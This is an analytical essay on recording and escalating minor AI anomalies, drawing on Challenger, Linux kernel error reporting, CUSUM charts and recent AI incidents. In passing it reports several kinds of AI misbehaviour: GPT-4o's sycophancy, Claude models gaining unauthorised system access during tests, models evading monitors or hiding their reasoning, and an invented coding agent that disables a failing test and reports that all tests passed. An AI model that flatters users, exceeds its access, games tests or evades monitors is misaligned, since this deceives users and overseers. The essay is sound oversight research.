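People can become less worried each time they see the same warning sign. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how people at NASA came to accept this damage, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers noticed a sign of danger and officials acknowledged it. The engineers then reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. In each review, the engineers compared the latest damage with what had been accepted in the previous one. Over about nine years the standard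 moved from cautious to very risky, although nobody had decided to lower it.

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers tried to solve the problem by adding heat-resistant putty as a further seal, and the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade managers.

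Safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened 29% of the time:

0.95^24 ≈ 0.29

The O-ring damage and the disaster shared a cause, the design of the joint. Damage on one flight did not weaken the rings on the next, but it did contribute to the disaster, because each harmless case made people more willing to launch. No inspection of the hardware could have found this effect. Something similar can happen with AI errors that leave no trace in memory or files. Kasneci and Kasneci argue, again without measurements, that quiet AI failures look so much like normal operation that organisations come to treat them as normal, which weakens the checking habits that would have caught later errors.

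Vaughan does not portray the engineers as ignoring an obvious alarm. In a later essay, *System Effects*, she points out that many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission. O-ring damage was one of many problems, and it stood out as the important one only after the accident.

### What testers noticed before the sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what staff knew before the release.

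The model did well on most of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

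OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Faulty training caused both the testers' unease and the harm to users. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each seemingly beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users tend to like flattery, so they approved of the model in the trial partly because of the fault.

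OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when user trials look good.

### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Users' complaints about Anthropic's Claude Code over a month in spring 2026 described the fault itself, whereas OpenAI's testers had a vague impression before release. The complaints were early only in that they came before Anthropic had traced the decline to its three changes.

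The workaround for lost words that Anthropic's engineers added in December 2024 is a closer match to NASA's putty. The earlier anomaly and the later failure were closely related, and the warning was easier to forget because the fix seemed to work.

### The trouble with hindsight

Challenger, the sycophancy update and the Claude Code complaints are well known because they involved failures. Investigators worked backwards from the failures and found earlier signs. They had much less reason to look for the same signs before launches and updates that went well.

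An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, and 5 turn out to have a serious problem. Testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 good ones.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Testers uneasy | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Testers not uneasy | 1 | 76 | 77 |

Testers sensed trouble in 80% of the five failures, but only 17% of the updates that made them uneasy had a serious problem, as the first row shows. Someone who studies only the failures may therefore think the warning was more reliable than it was, and wonder how the company could have ignored it. The warning is still useful, because an update that makes testers uneasy is about 13 times as likely to have a serious problem as one that does not. A manager who hears that testers are uneasy has good reason to test further, but little reason to assume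 the update is bad.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It does not report how often testers felt that the other updates were slightly off, so outsiders cannot compare such warnings with failures across the updates. Schroeder and colleagues could make this comparison for memory chips because Google's servers counted every correctable error, including those on modules that never failed.

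## Recording minor anomalies, including those that raise no error

Premise 4 assumes that people who run AI systems can record anomalies when they happen, as Google's servers did with memory errors. A complete record is hard to get even for Linux, where the kernel itself writes the report.

### How kernel reports reach engineers

Once an error report is in a machine's log file, other programs have to pass it on. Guo and colleagues write that the Red Hat collection received reports from tools that came with Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu. Each tool searched the log for new reports, tried to discard any it had seen before, and submitted the rest, often after asking the user.

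A company that owns all its machines can collect the reports centrally. *Automating Linux Kernel Crash Analysis with LLMs* (Arges, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with Linux servers in more than 330 cities, does this. Each server forwards its kernel log to a program called Sentry, which removes duplicates, groups similar reports from across the network and notifies the Linux team. After a panic, a second kernel starts and saves a copy of the machine's memory for engineers to examine.

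Sentry receives about 1 million events a month and merges them into about 80 issues. The Linux team is too small to read the events one by one.

Sentry groups errors by comparing their call traces, which can split one bug into several groups if its traces differ between kernel versions, or merge two bugs that leave similar traces. In one investigation, an AI agent found two bugs where the engineers had at first seen only one.

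Guo and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they looked for the parts of the kernel that produced the most invalid pointers. Many of the errors occurred in a basic locking function that was probably sound. In 74% of these cases, file-system code had called the function, so counting errors by the function that failed would have attributed them to the wrong part of the kernel.

### Lost reports, duplicates and misleading counts

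Reports can also be lost without a crash, if new messages fill the buffer before klogd copies it. Guo and colleagues used taint flags as well as the error counter to look for missing reports. They could check 37,265 reports that had a flag for an earlier warning or oops, and the preceding report was missing for 47% of them. From this they estimated that the collection lacked at least 9% of all reports.

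About 40% of the reports in the collection were also probably duplicates. The researchers could not be sure, because a machine that hits the same bug twice can produce two nearly identical reports. The kernel marks many reports with an identifier that would settle the question, but Fedora's tool removed it. The tool used by Debian and Ubuntu kept the identifier, but each time it restarted, it lost its record of which reports it had already sent.

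Most reports came from Debian and Fedora. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the reporting tools included with them, rather than to their popularity or reliability. Red Hat seems to have made submission more automatic for two of the three Fedora releases with the most reports. Ranking Linux distributions by the number of reports would therefore have penalised those with the best reporting tools. An AI company would make the same mistake if it added a "report a problem" button to one product and then compared complaints across products.

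Guo and colleagues suggest assigning a unique identifier each time a machine starts and numbering every report that follows. A missing number would then indicate a lost report, and a repeated number would indicate a duplicate. The numbering could still go wrong because two processors can update the counter at the same moment, and a lock to prevent that could be damaged by the error the kernel is trying to report.

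### AI failures that trigger no alert

All these problems arise after the kernel detects an error. A silent failure triggers no error message or alert when it happens, so there is no report to lose or duplicate.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tried to measure how common such failures are. The study collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. An incident counted as silent if no monitoring alert fired and somebody discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. By this definition, 19 of the 36 incidents (53%) were silent:

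| Where the failure lay | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connections between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation and monitoring | 5 | 5 |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Servers and other infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **36** | **19** |

The median time to detection ranged from 2 hours for infrastructure failures to 30 days for failures of evaluation and monitoring.

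The 53% is close to the 51% of incidents in Paul and Nandy's collection that passed every health check, but it is a rough figure. Even a random sample of 36 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The evaluation failures are also silent by definition, because they are faults in the monitoring that should have raised the alert. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

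The choice of incidents matters more. If an alert leads engineers to fix a fault in ten minutes, the case is unlikely to reach a court or a newspaper, so the collection probably has too few failures that raised an alert. It also has no undiscovered failures, all of which are silent. Nobody knows which gap is larger. One source is the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which was not an AI system in the usual sense.

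Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer sorted 20 of them and put each in the same group as Bajaj had, but did not check the "silent" label.

Other evidence suggests that automatic monitoring catches more than half of problems in some settings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Cloud operators deal with many server failures, which are easier to detect automatically.

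Better monitoring could detect some silent failures. Bajaj concludes that existing methods could have caught most of the failures in evaluation, model behaviour and connections to other software, but nobody had put those methods in place. Pandey describes a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5. Monitoring variety would have caught the change, but somebody would first have had to think of measuring it.

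### Near misses and the volume of alerts

Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries formally record near misses to help detect danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The law does little to fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 goes a little further by covering a frontier model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. Neither law would require a company to report an agent's blocked attempt to delete a customer database.

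The public AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm. But it depends on public submissions and news coverage, and an attempt that a company's own software blocked may never become public.

Requiring companies to report every near miss would create more work for them and for the authorities receiving the reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that operators already struggle with the number of alerts, since people have to check which ones are genuine. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer incidents but usually raises more false alarms. Still, some harms look trivial individually and become severe only in aggregate, and a system that reports only serious cases would miss them.

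### What AI developers record

Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly describe monitoring their models' outputs, and six offer a channel for reporting problems. These figures cover only what the companies publish, which may differ from what they do internally.

Anthropic has disclosed an unusual amount about its own monitoring, including failures. Its February 2026 risk report lists automatic reviews of how Anthropic staff used Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and ways for outside users to report problems.

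That July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A mistake in an outside tester's setup had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had mostly not covered evaluations. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

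Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed old runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, put the number of runs reviewed at 141,006 and asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi (2026) cites the late discovery as a reason to doubt the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour.

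Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. For its cybersecurity tests, it added a program that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also plans to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with set criteria for what to include.

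Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so there were no logs that might have exposed the fault.

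But the raw transcripts survived. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A kernel cannot keep its full history, but an AI operator can often keep the whole transcript and search it months later for a kind of anomaly that nobody had thought of at the time. Premise 4 therefore holds fairly well for an agent's visible actions, even when no check fires. Someone still has to find the anomaly, however, and the transcript may not include all of the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models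 increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a transcript shows less of how they reached their answers.

### What a useful log entry contains

A full transcript is too long to compare with thousands of others, so each known anomaly also needs a short entry in a standard form. These fields would cover most of what an investigator needs:

- **Session and entry number.** As in the scheme that Guo and colleagues suggest, numbering the entries within each session reveals gaps and duplicates.
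- **Versions.** The entry should identify the model, its standing instructions, its tools and settings, and the server that ran it. Anthropic's 2025 faults were hard to trace partly because they produced different symptoms on different machines.
- **Task.** This field holds the user's request and the permissions the agent had. Without them, a reviewer cannot tell whether an odd action was legitimate.
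- **Action proposed and action taken.** If software blocks a deletion, the database looks the same as if nothing had happened. The proposed action is the only evidence of a near miss.
- **Check that fired.** The entry should say whether a coded rule, another model or a person detected the anomaly, since they make different kinds of mistakes. If somebody found it in a later review, the entry should say that too.
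- **Recovery.** The agent may have corrected the error, tried again, stopped or carried on. Errors that the agent corrected belong in the log as well, because good recovery can hide a fault that is getting worse.
- **State left behind.** This covers changed files, saved notes, database entries and messages already sent. Unlike the kernel after an oops, an agent's software can list most of the changes the agent made with its tools.
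- **Earlier anomalies in the session.** Like the error counter in an oops report, this field tells the reader to look for an earlier problem first.

The software around the agent should write the entry, using its own record of the agent's actions, and store it where the agent cannot change it. It should also save the entry before the agent continues, in case of a crash.

The entry leaves out the cause, which is rarely known at the time. An investigator can add it later. Arges warns that AI models investigating kernel crashes claim to have found the "smoking gun" when they have not, and advises engineers to treat each claim as a hypothesis until a test confirms it.

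### Marks that travel with an agent's work

A log entry helps only people who look for it, so someone who opens a file months later may not know that something went wrong in the session that wrote it. Linux addresses a similar problem with taint flags, which stay set until the machine restarts.

An AI system could mark a session as soon as an anomaly occurs. Any file, memory note or answer the session then produced would carry the mark and the number of the anomaly's log entry. A later session that read a marked file would also be marked, and so would its output.

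From the mark, a person or program would learn that something happened earlier and where to read about it, though the file could still be correct. A developer could also use marks to keep doubtful sessions out of training data, although such exclusions can fail. According to The Next Web, one of Anthropic's own models reviewed the August risk report and pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

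Marks can also spread too far to be useful. Suppose that agents work in rounds, 1% of sessions in each round have an anomaly of their own, and every session after the first round reads five notes chosen at random from the round before. (These numbers are invented.) If m is the share of marked sessions in one round, the share in the next is

1 − 0.99 × (1 − m)^5

The share of marked sessions is 1% in the first round, 6% in the second, 27% in the third and 79% in the fourth. By the fifth round it is over 99.9%, so the mark no longer distinguishes one session from another.

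One remedy is to record how many steps separate a file from the original anomaly, so that a reader can ignore distant anomalies. Another is to let a reviewer remove the mark from a file after checking it. Linux does not allow this, but a single note or file is much easier to check than a whole kernel. The log entry should remain after the mark is removed.

### An entry for the disabled test

Here is an invented entry for the coding agent that disabled a failing test and reported that every test had passed:

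| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session and entry | Session 8841, entry 2 |
| Versions | Coding model 3.1, instructions version 14, server 27 |
| Task | "Add discount codes to the checkout page." The agent may edit any file in the project |
| Action proposed | Edit the test file so that the refund test does not run |
| Action taken | The same edit. The agent then ran the other 211 tests and told the user that all tests passed |
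| Check that fired | A coded rule that compares the tests run before and after the work: 212 before, 211 after |
| Recovery | None. The agent finished the task |
| State left behind | The refund test is disabled in the saved code, and refunds may not work |
| Earlier anomalies | Entry 1: the refund test failed eleven minutes earlier |
| Marks | The session, the saved code and the agent's final message |

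The entry is not an accusation that the agent cheated. The refund test may have been out of date, and a programmer who knows the project could probably find out in a few minutes. If it was, they can note this in the log and remove the marks. Otherwise, whoever works on the code next will know that one test is missing and which part of the program to check.

Entry 1 matters because the same test failed before the agent disabled it. With only entry 2, a reviewer would know that a test was missing but not that it had just failed, possibly because of a fault.

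### What recording costs

Transcripts can contain medical questions, passwords and company secrets. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little sensitive data as possible, but acknowledge that this can make it harder to trace what happened. Even after names are removed, other details can sometimes identify a person.

Privacy rules also affect which users a record represents. In a pilot that let outside researchers study how people use Claude, Anthropic left out all data from business customers. For Claude Code, it sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Staff also checked every group of results before sharing it. These precautions are sensible, but researchers could learn little from the pilot about anomalies in agents that businesses run.

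Storing text is fairly cheap. If a service handles a million sessions a day and each transcript is 100 kilobytes, a year of transcripts takes up about 36 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Copies of the files an agent changed could take up far more space. Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. Deleting transcripts after a month would protect users, but if Anthropic had done that on its contractor platforms, it could not have reviewed all eleven months of transcripts.

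Storing records of anomalies is easier than finding time to review them. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than staff could deal with the flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

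Not every entry needs immediate attention. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight, which can stop a single harmful output, and reviews of combined data over days or weeks, which can reveal a gradual change. A blocked attempt to delete a database may justify an alert, while a disabled test can usually wait for code review.

Reviewers should also read some sessions that nothing has flagged, because this is the only way to estimate how much the monitors miss. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 such sessions chosen at random and finds no anomaly. If 1% of them contained one, the chance of this result would be

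0.99^300 ≈ 5%

The true rate is therefore probably below 1%, provided the reviewer would have recognised an anomaly. A service with a million sessions a day could still have thousands of silent failures daily.

Staff may also hesitate to report a problem that they or a colleague caused. US aviation addresses this reluctance through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes to it, and NASA removes the names before sharing reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

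An AI company could similarly promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes that they report promptly, and have someone other than their manager receive the reports. But it should not treat the number of reports as a measure of safety, because people will probably report more if they trust the system. Fedora and Debian seemed to have more kernel errors because their tools were better at reporting them.

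Lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour can also distort the record, because training can then favour misbehaviour that the monitor does not detect. When Anthropic added a monitor to its higher-risk training environments, it adapted the design to avoid teaching models to evade the monitor.

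## When repeated minor anomalies should trigger escalation

Operators can't act on every entry in a large log, so they need rules for when repeated anomalies should go to someone with more authority or lead to a stronger response. A rule can count anomalies over a system's lifetime, count them within a time window, add up the excess over the normal rate, or score each one's severity, and each approach misses a different kind of failure.

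Suppose an AI service completes 1,000,000 agent tasks a day, in 20,000 sessions of 50 tasks, and 0.1% of tasks contain a minor anomaly. (These numbers are invented.) The service then has 1,000 anomalies on an average day.

### Counting over a lifetime

The oops limit that Horn's patch added to Linux is a lifetime count, because only a restart sets the counter back to zero.

With the kernel's default limit of 10,000, the AI service would trigger an alert after ten days even if nothing had changed. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would take almost three years. A lifetime count therefore depends on traffic as much as on the fault rate. It also reacts slowly to a sudden fault. If the anomaly rate doubled just after a restart, the alert would still take five days.

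The kernel's limit on oopses makes sense because each oops can leak references, and the leaks add up until the machine restarts. The operator of an AI system could similarly keep a lifetime count of anomalies whose damage accumulates, such as false notes in an agent's memory. The count should fall whenever somebody corrects a note.

### Counting within a time window

xi0n, who suggested a time window for the oops limit, was worried about long-running machines. A faulty driver for an obscure device might cause a harmless oops now and then, until the machine one day reached the limit and panicked "seemingly out of the blue". With a time window, old oopses stop counting.

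The programming language Erlang has a rule of this kind. *Supervisor Behaviour*, in Erlang's documentation, describes supervisors, which are processes that start other processes and restart them when they fail. Each supervisor has a limit on the number of restarts within a set number of seconds. If it exceeds the limit, it terminates all the processes below it and then itself. The supervisor one level up either restarts it or terminates too, so a recurring failure passes upward until a restart clears it or the whole application stops.

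The default is one restart in five seconds. The documentation explains several ways to choose badly:

- **Ignoring bursts.** Limits of 5 restarts in 30 seconds and 1 in 6 seconds allow the same long-term rate. But the stricter-looking one gives up after two quick failures, even if a third attempt would have worked.
- **Making the period too short.** With a limit of 10 restarts in one second, a process can crash ten times a second forever.
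- **Making the period too long.** With a limit of 5 in an hour, a burst of five crashes and a single crash almost an hour later count as one problem, although they are probably separate.
- **Using the same limit at every level.** Limits multiply. If two levels each allow 10 restarts, a faulty process can restart 100 times before the application stops.

Limits multiply in organisations too. If a team reports to its manager after every ten anomalies, and the manager informs the company's leaders after ten such reports, the leaders hear about the problem after about a hundred anomalies.

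For the AI service, a natural window is one day. If anomalies occur independently, the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily count typically varies by chance, is

√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

Suppose a system averages 1,000 anomalies a day. An alert set to go off above 1,096 in a day, three standard deviations over the average, would go off by chance about once every two years. If the average rose by 10%, to 1,100 a day, the alert would usually go off within a few days.

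A session can serve as a much shorter window. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 tasks out of 50, so the expected number of sessions per day with at least three anomalies is roughly

20,000 × 19,600 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.4

Three anomalies in one session should therefore happen about twice in five days, which is rare enough for someone to look at each case.

### The dispute over the oops limit

xi0n's suggestion drew several replies, which appear in LWN's *Comments on "Averting excessive oopses"*. A reader called developer122 objected that an attacker could get around a time window simply by waiting longer. The same reader pointed out that infrequent oopses would go unnoticed while the corruption they caused stayed in place. Another reader, mathstuf, preferred a plain counter because it depends on fewer parts of a kernel that is already malfunctioning.

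Another reader, sammythesnake, doubted that a lifetime count would often stop a healthy machine, because one that ran long enough to collect 10,000 harmless oopses would probably need a restart for a kernel upgrade anyway. farnz added that owners who want a machine to keep running through oopses can turn the limit off. adobriyan wanted a much lower limit, a small multiple of the number of processors.

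Whether to count all anomalies or only those within a recent window depends on whether the damage lasts. If an anomaly leaves nothing behind, it eventually becomes weak evidence about the system's present state and can drop out of the count. But if each anomaly leaves a false record or a leaked reference, a window discards evidence of damage that is still there.

Suppose a patient attacker causes 20 extra anomalies a day in the AI service, raising the average from 1,000 to 1,020. That adds 7,300 anomalies in a year, but the daily count reaches the limit of 1,096 only about three times. A lifetime limit would not help either, because ordinary anomalies would use up most of it.

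### Adding up the excess

Factories have long used a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to notice small but lasting changes in quality. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives the formula for detecting a rise:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with S_0 = 0

Here z_t is how many standard deviations the latest measurement is above normal, and k is an allowance for small variations. The running sum S_t grows when z_t is above k and shrinks when it is below. S_t never falls below zero, so a long run of low measurements can't offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a chosen limit, h. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the size of the change the operator wants to detect quickly.

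Suppose the operator of the AI service wants to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, or 32 anomalies a day. That makes k = 0.5, and h = 5 is a common choice. The formula is easier to follow in plain counts, as in the documentation for AIM-CU, a monitoring tool from DIDSR, a research group at the US Food and Drug Administration. Each day the operator subtracts the normal 1,000 and an allowance of 16 from the count, and adds the result to the running sum. The alarm goes off above 160:

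| Day | Anomalies | Difference from 1,016 | Running sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,044 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 1,005 | −11 | 17 |
| 3 | 1,061 | 45 | 62 |
| 4 | 1,038 | 22 | 84 |
| 5 | 1,052 | 36 | 120 |
| 6 | 1,019 | 3 | 123 |
| 7 | 1,058 | 42 | 165 |

No day comes close to the daily limit of 1,096, but the running sum raises the alarm on day 7. On average, it would take about 10 days to detect a rise of 32 a day, while the daily limit would take about 45. It would take three to four weeks to detect the attacker who adds 20 anomalies a day. Its false alarms would be about as rare as those of the daily limit.

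CUSUM can only detect a change from the normal rate. If a fault was already present when the operator measured that rate, the fault counts as normal. If the operator updates the normal rate every month, CUSUM will rarely detect a rise of 1% a month, even though the rate will be 13% higher after a year. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they compared each case of O-ring damage with the last one they had accepted.

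AIM-CU keeps a second running sum for falls in the number of anomalies. An unexpected fall may be good news, or it may mean that the logging has stopped working. When a setting switched off the filters and their logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms, nobody noticed for eleven months. In the invented service, a day with no recorded anomalies would set off the second alarm at once.

### Scoring severity

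All these counts weight every anomaly equally. If an agent tries to delete a customer database and a permission check blocks it, the daily count rises from 1,000 to 1,001. With a severity score, that one event can be enough to trigger escalation.

Linux has a simple version of this, since it can apply separate limits to warnings and oopses. A patch by Cook (2022) prepared the oops limit to work the same way as the warning limit.

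An error's severity depends on what the system is for. In the LWN discussion, farnz gives the example of a laptop whose networking code fails in certain cases. Its owner can still save files and restart, but losing the keyboard and mouse would leave no way to control the machine. A network server hardly needs a keyboard, but the networking fault would make it useless. Similarly, an invented citation matters less in a casual chat than in a court filing.

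A severity score also has to cover what could have happened. If it measures only actual harm, a blocked deletion scores zero.

The table compares the rules on the invented service:

| What happens | Lifetime limit of 10,000 | More than 1,096 in a day | Running sum above 160 | Any one severe anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Alert after 10 days | False alert every 2 years or so | False alert every 2 to 3 years | No alert |
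| Anomalies rise by 3.2% | Alert after 10 days | Alert after about 45 days | Alert after about 10 days | No alert |
| Anomalies rise by 10% | Alert after 9 days | Alert after about 2 days | Alert after about 2 days | No alert |
| An agent tries once to delete a customer database | No effect | No effect | No effect | Immediate alert |

An operator can use several rules at once, since counting takes little compute. A daily limit or running sum combined with a severity score would cover every row of the table. But each extra rule adds false alerts that somebody has to check.

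### When anomalies come in clusters

The figures for the daily limit, the running sum and the session rule assume that anomalies are independent. Anomalies often won't be, because a mistake in a model's context can lead to more mistakes, and a broken tool can spoil every task that uses it in a session.

Suppose the same 1,000 daily anomalies occur in 200 sessions, with five in each. The average daily count is unchanged, but its standard deviation rises from 32 to about 70, because the number of affected sessions has a standard deviation of about 14 and each session adds five anomalies. The daily limit of 1,096 would now produce a false alert about every 12 days instead of every two years, and the session rule would produce 200 alerts a day instead of 0.4.

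Counting affected sessions instead of anomalies prevents the false alerts, provided the operator sets a new limit, but it doesn't make a rise easier to detect. A 10% increase means 20 more affected sessions, which is still only 1.4 standard deviations. If anomalies were independent, one day of data would show the rise as clearly as about five days do now.

Anomalies can also cluster in time. Business customers may give agents harder tasks on Mondays, or a large new customer may arrive. It is therefore safer to estimate normal variation from past daily counts than from a formula, and to compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

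If the operator expects two sessions in five days to have three or more anomalies each and finds a thousand such sessions, the anomalies within sessions are connected. The count doesn't show whether they cause one another or share a cause.

### Which anomalies count as the same problem

Someone has to define a repeat before repeated anomalies can be counted. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model does to many people.

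Li and colleagues, whose statistical method has to recognise new kinds of failure, describe three ways to decide whether a failure has occurred before:

- **Fixed categories.** The developer writes a list of failure types in advance. This is simple, but a new kind of failure may not fit any of them.
- **Existing fixes.** A failure counts as familiar if the fixes for earlier failures would also have prevented it. For example, a check that no tests have disappeared would cover an agent that disables a test and an agent that deletes one.
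- **Similarity.** Software compares the new failure with earlier ones, perhaps using embeddings. This needs no list, but somebody has to choose how similar two failures must be.

Grouping by fix is the most useful for repairs, since everything in a group needs the same work. It is less useful for a fault nobody understands yet, because there is no fix to compare.

The size of the groups affects whether a new fault is visible. Suppose the service's 1,000 daily anomalies normally fall into 100 groups of about 10, and an update to a calendar tool then causes 60 extra anomalies a day, all of the same type. If the operator puts all anomalies into one group, the total rises to 1,060, which is below the daily limit. If the software treats every differently worded error message as a separate problem, the 60 anomalies end up in 60 groups of one. If calendar errors have their own group, its count rises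 from 10 to 70, an increase that is obvious without statistics.

Watching many groups also produces more false alerts. A group that averages 10 a day would rarely reach a limit of 20 by chance, but across 100 such groups, one would reach it about every three days. With a limit of 25, a false alert would come only about once in seven months, and the calendar fault would still be far above the limit.

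No single way of grouping anomalies works for every fault. When Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers in 2025, grouping complaints by server might have revealed a pattern that grouping by topic would have hidden. If the log records the server, model version and tool for each anomaly, the operator can group the same entries in several ways.

### A test on ten real incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well escalation rules work on real cases. They first wrote a set of rules of their own, drawing on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. From 27 candidate criteria they arrived at eight, which an assessor applies in order:

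1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope, or do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control of a model? If so, escalate immediately, even without evidence of harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
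5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require cooperation between countries?
7. Did it cause permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The possible outcomes are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (sharing information or offering support), and "discard" (no international response is needed). The bar for escalation is much higher than the one a company would use for its own log.

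For each of ten incidents, the team asked whether the rules would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of people use Grok, xAI's model, to make sexualised images of others without consent | Escalate |
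| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A linked network of websites plants false claims in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India stop an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI is unconfirmed | Discard |
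| A military uses AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |

The rules worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign, but less well for harm that builds up from many small cases.

At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 such images an hour. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but that the images together reached 4 or 5. The psychological case rested partly on OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An assessor usually can't tell from one conversation whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot. In both cases, only the fourth criterion, which groups incidents with a common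 cause, led to escalation.

However, the paper reports that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when the team used the scale's numerical definitions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the rules had no way to combine those scores. On a strict reading, neither case would have passed the severity test even after grouping. The outcome seems to have depended on the team's judgement, and the paper notes that regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe.

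A company could have the same gap. Suppose a chatbot update makes answers slightly less accurate, slightly more flattering and slightly more careless with personal details. If a different team handles each problem, every team may see a low score. The company could count three moderate problems as one severe problem, but it would then have to treat quite different harms as comparable. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that severity scales involve such value judgements.

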